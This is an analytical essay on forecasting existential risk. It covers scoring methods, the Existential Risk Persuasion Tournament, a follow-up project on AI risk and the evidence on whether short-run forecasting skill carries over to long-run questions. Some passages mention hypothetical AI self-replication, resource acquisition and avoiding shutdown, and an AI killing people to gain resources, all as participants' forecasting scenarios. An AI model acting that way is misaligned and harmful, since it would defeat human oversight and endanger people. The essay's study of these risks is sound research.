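The second study was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths as things stood and under 13 hypothetical policies or policy combinations. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

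Agreement between the teams did not guarantee accuracy. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. That is a large miss, but the total still fell near the forecasters' 75th percentile. Reciprocal scoring would have given them the same score if the total had been 280,000.

### When the consensus is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward agreement, so they penalise a minority that is right. They also can't detect an error that everyone shares. In the model above, if a flaw in the data shifts everyone's evidence by the same amount, the forecasters still match one another and nobody's payment falls.

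Defenders reply that the crowd is usually more accurate than those who disagree with it. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) use simulations and analytical arguments to argue that agreement is evidence of competence when people's estimates are independent and unbiased. Karger and colleagues add that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, and that someone with good evidence should expect other diligent people to find it too.

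Suppose 70% of the forecasters on each team put a risk at 0.4% and the other 30% correctly put it at 3%. The median is 0.4%, so reciprocal scoring gives the majority no penalty and each minority forecaster a penalty of 6.76 squared percentage points. Proxy scoring against the average, 1.18%, gives each minority forecaster a penalty more than five times that of each majority forecaster. If the organiser then drops the worst scorers, the average falls to 0.4%, which is further from the true chance.

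The defenders' reply works in this case only if the minority's evidence persuades people. For the other team's median to reach 3%, more than 20 of every 70 people in its majority must change their minds. That could happen if the minority has found a new fact that anyone can check. If the two sides instead disagree about how to weigh familiar arguments, members of the minority can foresee that the median will stay at 0.4%, and they score best by saying 0.4% themselves. This problem arose in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring.

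Some methods try to correct for a mistaken crowd. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes one called surrogate scoring, which treats the crowd's answer as a noisy signal and adjusts for its error rates. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that surrogate scoring tracked accuracy slightly better than proxy scoring across 14 datasets. But nobody has a record of how often crowds are wrong about extinction.

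Another approach, which Scientific American's *Hive Mind* credits to a team led by the economist Drazen Prelec, is to favour answers that are more popular than people expected. If 30% of people give an answer and the group predicted only 15%, the method favours that answer even though most people reject it. The idea is that people who know about a common mistake expect others to make it, while people making the mistake expect everyone to agree with them. The method is less promising when both sides know each other's arguments and roughly how many people hold each view, since neither answer will then be surprisingly popular.

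Organisers could also pay forecasters to predict each camp's median separately. Forecasters could then report 3% for one camp and 0.4% for the other without losing money because of their own views. Their scores would measure how well they understand both camps but wouldn't show which camp is right.

### Short-run indicator questions

Organisers need an outcome to find out which camp of forecasters is right. They can use indicator questions, which resolve within a few years and whose answers should depend on who is right. Organisers can score these forecasts with the ordinary Brier score, and the answers also give everyone a reason to move towards one camp's view.

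Suppose two camps disagree about the danger from engineered pandemics, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Event by 2030 | Worried camp | Sceptical camp | Observer's confidence in worried camp if yes | If no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators confirm a serious attempt to build a pandemic pathogen | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% | 20 points |
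| An engineered pathogen kills a million people | 5% | 0.5% | 91% | 49% | About 2 points |
| Governments increase spending on biosecurity | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | None |

The figures come from Bayes' rule. In the first row, a "yes" is three times as likely if the worried camp is right, so it moves the observer's odds from 1:1 to 3:1. For an observer who starts at even odds, the average change in probability is half the gap between the two camps' forecasts. A million deaths would be very strong evidence, but the event is so unlikely that she will probably learn almost nothing from the question.

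As well as a wide gap, the question needs an answer that would change what people believe about the long-run risk. An organiser can check this by asking for conditional forecasts in advance. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.4% and the chance of a "yes" at 20%. If she says a "yes" would raise her estimate to 1.2%, then a "no" must lower it to 0.2%, since 0.2 × 1.2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.4%. If she would stay at 0.4% either way, she considers the question irrelevant to the long-run risk, even if her forecast on it proves badly wrong. Getting these forecasts early also makes it harder for either camp to explain away a result it dislikes.

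Several indicators can be much more informative than one. Three independent questions like the first in the table would move the observer from even odds to 27:1 if all three resolved "yes". Real indicators often share causes, so together they usually provide less evidence. If the camps expect the same events until 2050 and disagree only about what follows, no short-run question can show which is more likely to be right.

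Someone still has to judge which questions are relevant. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments of a question's "probativeness", meaning how much its answer should change people's minds. This would bring back the consensus problem in a milder form, because a minority might be right about which early warning matters.

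## What happened when superforecasters and domain experts forecast existential risk together?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave superforecasters and domain experts the same questions, put them in teams together and paid them to persuade one another. After four months, few people had changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. According to Astral Codex Ten, the hope had been that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good estimates.

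### The 2022 tournament

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, although the organisers' summary page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swaps the two numbers. The organisers recruited experts by writing to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. They judged applicants by their publications and work history, and chose 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, plus 15 people who study long-run risks in general. Some were well-published researchers, while others were graduate students or worked at think tanks.

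Participants forecast in four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's estimates to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, describes the first three. Everyone began by forecasting alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and members of the combined teams debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

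The superforecasters and domain experts debated 59 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate and human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute now counts 172 questions, presumably because many of the originals asked about several dates or quantities. Some, such as one about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, were due to resolve within two or three years, and others not until 2100.

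The organisers paid for accuracy on the earlier questions and used reciprocal scoring on the later ones. They also paid for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate, so an expert who knew something important about AI had a financial reason to explain it well.

### The estimates

The table combines the overall figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) with figures for AI and nuclear war. In the rows for a single danger, the experts specialize in that danger.

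| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

Superforecasters and domain experts were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. As a ratio, they disagreed almost as much about extinction from nuclear war, which people have studied since the 1940s. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. Differences in knowledge of AI do not easily explain this pattern on their own. Some of the gap probably comes from a more general difference in how easily people can imagine civilisation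 failing.

The medians look more precise than they are. The organisers' confidence intervals describe only the uncertainty about where each group's median lies, and a group can agree closely on a number that is badly wrong. Question wording can also change the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Wording probably affects superforecasters and experts much less, because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and many of the experts had already settled on a number. But even a small fraction of that effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

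### Were the experts unusually worried?

About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider existential risk one of the world's most important problems. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People who think extinction is very unlikely rarely make a career of preventing it, so a sample of experts like this one will tend to give high estimates whatever the true risk is.

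The tournament's AI experts don't look like an alarmist fringe when compared with AI researchers who did not volunteer for a tournament about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 respondents to a large 2023 survey of AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, while the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3%. The comparison is rough, because the survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction and set no deadline, and the survey came after a year of rapid progress in AI. All three differences should push the survey's figure up.

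*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the AI experts who were least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. An organiser who recruits people based on their machine-learning papers will therefore probably get lower estimates of risk than one who recruits people who study AI safety. The survey can't show which group is the better choice, because learning the arguments for concern may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

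Other critics thought the tournament had too little expertise in AI. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". Scott Alexander wondered whether some of the "AI experts" built robot arms and had never heard the arguments about extinction. The organisers replied that their sample included well-published AI researchers from leading labs. Both accounts could be true, since spreading 32 AI specialists over many teams would have left some teams with few, especially once people began to drop out.

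The superforecasters' low estimates may also depend on which superforecasters took part. Samotsvety, another forecasting group with a strong record, has given much higher estimates of AI risk. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and had deeper technical knowledge than the tournament's superforecasters, but warned that the two groups had answered differently worded questions.

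### Why so few people changed their minds

Selection can explain why the groups started far apart, but not why they stayed there. The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

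The first of these findings can also be explained without bias. If someone thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities, their forecasts should be ordinary for 2024 and alarming for 2100. The second is better evidence of bias, since participants had money at stake on predicting one another's answers. But they could misjudge one another's opinions about extinction without misjudging the risk itself. And if people can believe what they like because feedback is so far off, that applies to superforecasters as well as experts, so an organisation can't use this explanation to choose between their estimates.

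Participants mostly gave more mundane reasons. By the time the organisers merged the teams, people had been forecasting for months and many were tired. One participant recalled that the organisers had required forum activity in the first team stage but not in the mixed stage, when experts and superforecasters first met. Damien Laird, another participant, wrote that comments and messages declined as the tournament went on. Others found comment threads a poor way to explore a complicated disagreement and wished they could have talked on calls. Spending weeks with their own group first may also have made participants more loyal to it.

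About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, leaving roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. A superforecaster who wanted to hear the case for worrying about AI may have had few people left to ask. McCluskey admitted that he had been "unprepared to explain" why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had half forgotten that intelligent people disagreed.

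### A second attempt with 22 people

If fatigue and poor communication were the main obstacles to agreement, a smaller, better-supported group should have come closer to agreeing. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project they ran with such a group over eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 participants in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested the first candidates. Several members of the concerned group also had strong public forecasting records.

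The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Sceptics read introductory material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and look for events that might settle the argument.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap.

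Persuasion explains little even of the five-point fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main problem. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its summary of the other side's arguments closely matched the other side's own. The researchers call this "moderate" evidence in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can summarise an argument correctly without having thought hard about it, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. The researchers also chose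 participants for their opposing views, so the participants' stubbornness may not be typical of people with less settled opinions.

### What the disagreement turned on

Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

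Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind, and that society would react to early signs of danger. They also saw no strong reason to expect an AI system to aim to kill everyone. Concerned participants expected AI to speed up its own development. They thought that a system with almost any ambitious goal might kill people because they were in its way or to get the resources they depend on.

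The groups came closer together when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The next table gives the median chance that AI causes extinction, halves the human population or makes people's lives very bad:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

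(Each row is a separate median, so the first three rows need not add up to the last.) Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The two groups would give similar answers to an organisation asking whether AI deserves serious attention, but different answers to one deciding how much to spend in the next decade.

The sceptics doubted that AI would kill most of humanity, not merely that it would kill the last few survivors. When the researchers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

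Participants and researchers also proposed about 250 indicator questions, which they called "cruxes", most due to resolve by 2030. The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

Even this question would do little to narrow the disagreement. The researchers illustrate this with the pair whose expected change was the median of all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. "Blake", the sceptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and "Yael", from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%. If testers find these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If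 they don't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both thought testers probably would not find them. On average, the answer should narrow the gap by a little over one point, or about 5%.

So forecasts about the next few years explain only a small part of the disagreement, at least when each question is considered separately. The researchers did not ask how participants would respond if several surprising things happened together. They also found signs that people are poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly said new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started to take notice.

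The two groups reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, while concerned participants began with what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. One concerned participant, "Teshi", pointed out that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed the things that must go right for it to survive.

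Whether forecasters list the failures that extinction requires or the successes that survival requires can matter more than any single probability. Suppose one person thinks extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance. She gets a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of extinction. Another thinks survival requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance. He gets a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of survival, which leaves about a 67% chance of extinction even though he is fairly optimistic about every step. Debating the individual steps won't resolve their disagreement unless they first agree on which list describes the problem.

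Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. One question was whether at least three of five well-known researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Of the nine sceptics who answered, seven would not change their estimates. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, but it mattered much less to the concerned group.

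## Does skill on short-run questions carry over to long-run risks?

Neither group in the 2022 tournament could persuade the other, but an organisation might still choose between their estimates by checking which group forecast the next few years better. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions and found that the most accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than the least accurate. These data can't show that short-run skill is useless on long-run questions.

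### The first 38 results

The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate on them as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant.

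The superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that lasted a few months. Here they matched specialists in the specialists' own subjects, on questions that took two or three years to resolve, so some of their skill probably carried over to new topics and somewhat longer horizons. Matching the superforecasters was also a good result for the experts, who had not been selected for accuracy.

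Both groups scored far higher than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A typical member of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile in the tournament. Part of that lead probably reflects effort rather than talent, because the tournament participants worked in teams for months and competed for prizes.

However, individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no judgment. One rule is to predict that nothing will change, and the other is to extend the current trend. Both did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly.

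Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There is weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. On questions like these, an organisation would gain much more by combining many forecasts than by choosing between superforecasters and experts.

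### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the outcome that later occurred. The first three rows cover tests of language models on competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
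| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people expected, and this explains all four outcomes. Anyone who failed to foresee it would do badly on every row, so the four rows together are little stronger as evidence than a single row, or roughly 3 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios by Bayes' rule would give about 65 to 1.

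On climate technology, by contrast, the participants overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did. This made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. They may generally expect slow change, which is a better assumption for heavy industry than for software, but two fields are too few to be sure.

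The mistakes about AI matter more for existential risk, because the two groups' estimates of AI risk differ by the most percentage points. These mistakes weaken any low estimate that relies on AI improving slowly. They are much weaker evidence against the view of the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up project, who already expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100 but doubted that it would kill everyone.

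### Accurate forecasters and their views on extinction

The institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This evidence supports only the claim that selecting participants for short-run skill would not have shifted the group's estimate much. It does not show that skill fails to transfer, so people who forecast 2024 well may still have an advantage in forecasting 2100. To test whether skill transfers, researchers would have to compare short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, and nobody can score the long-run forecasts yet.

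Suppose the true risk is 3% and skill on short-run questions carries over perfectly. The skilled forecasters all give estimates between 2% and 4%, while the unskilled ones range from 0.1% to 30%. If both groups have a median of 3%, a forecaster's accuracy does not help predict whether her estimate is high or low. But relying on a single skilled forecaster is much safer than relying on a single unskilled one, because the skilled forecaster's estimate will be within one percentage point of the true risk.

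Short-run accuracy could also correlate with low extinction estimates even if skill doesn't carry over to long-run questions. In a quiet period, people who predict "no change" about everything get excellent scores, and they presumably give low estimates of extinction too. Their habit of predicting no change would then explain both the accuracy and the low estimates.

### Why a real link could stay hidden

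Even the weaker claim rests on limited data, because only about 111 people finished the tournament. With that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, and researchers would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only slightly more than half the time.

A correlation of 0.2 would not be trivial. Estimates of extinction risk vary enormously, so suppose that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten. The most accurate quarter of participants would average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy. Their typical estimate would then differ from the whole group's by about 0.25 powers of ten (0.2 × 1.27), or a factor of 1.8. The tournament's results can't rule out a shift of that size, though it would be much smaller than the sixfold gap between the median expert and the median superforecaster.

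The questions also overlapped. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the questions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 38 questions and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is about eight independent questions. Scores based on so little information depend heavily on luck, which hides any link between them and other measures.

The participants were also unusually good forecasters to begin with. This creates the same problem that would make IQ look irrelevant in a tournament open only to people with very high IQs. Statisticians call it range restriction. If r is the correlation in a broad population, the correlation within a selected group is roughly

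r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the spread of skill in the group divided by the spread in the population. Suppose that r is 0.5, a fairly strong link between forecasting skill and estimates of extinction. Among the top 2% of a bell curve, the spread of skill is about a third of the population's, so the correlation falls to 0.19. If half the variation in their scores is luck, it falls again, to 0.13. A study of 111 such people would detect it only about three times in ten.

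The example exaggerates the problem for this tournament. The organisers did not choose the experts for accuracy, and past scores are an imperfect measure of skill, so the real participants varied more in skill than a true top 2% would. But the example shows that a substantial link in the wider population could nearly vanish among people already strictly selected for skill. An organisation choosing among proven forecasters faces the same narrow range of skill, so it should not expect their short-run rankings to help much in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to use.

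### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Researchers have scored a few much older forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and educated non-specialists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, compared the answers with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, while the other always predicted the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better:

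| Topic | Horizon | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

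The nuclear experts did well even on 25-year forecasts. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise did not help on border questions, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has an equally good theory of why states break up.

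This is the best available evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but it is limited. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, including 4 nuclear experts, and 34 in 1997, including 11. The experts' advantage depends heavily on the cases of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance.

The group that did better on the nuclear questions at 5 years also did better at 25, but this doesn't prove that short-run skill carries over, because the forecasts were cumulative. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests settled the 1997 forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years all at once, so an expert who expected the tests got credit three times. A better test would score people on one set of events in the first five years and on different events in the next twenty.

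In the same study, the 1997 group estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts gave lower probabilities than the non-experts for the next 10 years (5% against 13%) and the next 25 (11% against 18%). No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%). As in the 2022 tournament, the better forecasters did not have a distinctive long-run view, so knowing who they were did not help to choose between long-run estimates.

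The experts' better score on nuclear war also depended on no nuclear attack happening. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had happened between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

### Older predictions and longer horizons

Many other long-range predictions exist, but most can't be scored properly. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, searched for useful track records on behalf of Open Philanthropy and found little to learn from. Predictions were often vague. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use by some date between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for their predictions. The researchers behind the best-known exercises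 apparently never checked the results.

Most of these studies also lacked a baseline, such as a simple rule to compare the forecasts with. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites one review in which 38–39% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for longer periods. The longer-range forecasts may have done worse because they were more ambitious, but without a baseline nobody can tell. In another review it cites, forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% correct on computers and communications and less than 50% correct in every other field. As with bombs and borders, the subject seems to matter as much as the horizon.

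Forecasts usually become less accurate as the time to resolution grows, a pattern the blogger niplav found on Metaculus. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes New York Fed research, based on decades of professional economic forecasts, which found that economists were fairly accurate about the near future but too confident about conditions a year or two ahead. If professional forecasters are overconfident at two years, an estimate for 2100 deserves a very wide margin of error.

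How fast accuracy falls is less clear. Muehlhauser checked the published scores from Tetlock's early work and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. People often cite that work as showing that expert forecasts fall to chance within five years. The Good Judgment Project's results can't settle the question, since most of its forecasts covered only one to six months ahead.

### Scored forecasts of AI progress

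Questions about AI that resolve within a year let us check faster whether people with particular long-run views forecast better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%.

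The 2025 group's median forecasts of test scores were mostly good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on a software engineering test (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%). These forecasts were much better than those in the 2022 tournament, but that is weak evidence that the 2025 group were better forecasters, because they were looking only one year ahead and had already seen how fast language models were improving.

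They did worse at predicting AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Their ranges were also too narrow, as only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the true figure. They put a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", which it did. Existential-risk questions are more like these questions about consequences than like questions about test scores.

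Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group forecast the test results slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). As in the tournament, people with very different long-run expectations were about equally good at predicting the next few years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a larger comparison now under way, in which the Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys to track forecasts of AI's abilities, adoption and effects. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), one of the first surveys, collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for AI tests were again low, but people disagreed widely. For instance,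 a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030. The institute plans to identify who was most accurate on such questions and then look at what those people believe about other topics.

The panel's forecasts may be better evidence of who understands AI progress than of who is right about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), panellists estimated when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. If the two groups expect powerful AI at about the same time but still disagree about the danger, their records on AI's abilities won't show which group is right about it.

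### Arguments about transfer

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks that excellent short-run forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-run questions. One reason Sempere gives in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* is that they cannot practise on long-run questions. Someone who forecasts elections can make a prediction, see the result and correct her method many times a year, but no one gets such feedback on questions about 2100.

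Forecasters may learn the wrong lessons from the feedback they do get. Someone who follows the rule "things will change more slowly than you think" will do well on six-month questions and climb the rankings. Over decades, small changes accumulate and the same rule can fail badly. The superforecasters' low forecasts for AI only two or three years ahead are consistent with this worry.

Sempere also describes a world with a 2% chance of a great disaster each year. Until one happens, people who say "about zero" have a better record than people who say 2%. The chance that 20 years will pass without a disaster is two in three. If they do, a platform that promoted its most accurate members would have filled its top ranks with people who ignore the danger.

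Short-run forecasters also rarely need to imagine something unprecedented. A forecaster who updates correctly on evidence will still go wrong if the true explanation is not among those she is considering, and Sempere suspects that this is common in forecasts about AI. He points out that hardly anyone foresaw the rise of large language models. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* raises the related objection that a distant outcome depends on so many uncertain steps that the tournament's long-run forecasts resemble an opinion poll.

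The last objection seems too strong, because a forecaster can estimate a cumulative risk without predicting every step. Tetlock and colleagues compare the forecaster to an engineer who can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can say that a steep slope and shallow foundations make a slide more likely. Similarly, the nuclear experts of 1997 did not know when Pakistan would test a bomb, but they knew that it had the means and a strong motive.

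Some forecasting skills also apply at any horizon, such as understanding how risk builds up over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and each year is independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A careless forecaster might say 1%, or add up the yearly risks and say 100%. An organiser can check this kind of consistency immediately. In the 25-year study, people's longer-range forecasts were closer to the correct formula than to simple addition. But experts did not follow the formula significantly more closely than non-experts, so the study provides little evidence that this skill explains the experts' accuracy.

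The most general argument that forecasting skill carries over is that giving track records no weight is also an extreme position. It requires certainty that nothing that helps people forecast three years ahead also helps them forecast thirty. Tetlock and colleagues consider such certainty unreasonable, and they seem right. A sensible default is to assume that skill declines as questions become more distant and less familiar, at a rate nobody has measured well.

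Even if short-run skill partly carries over to long-run risks, an organiser must still choose among forecasters who have excellent records but disagree, as Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters do about AI. Short-run accuracy offers little help with that choice.

When the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, researchers can test whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one.

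## How much individual skill should a team trade for different viewpoints?

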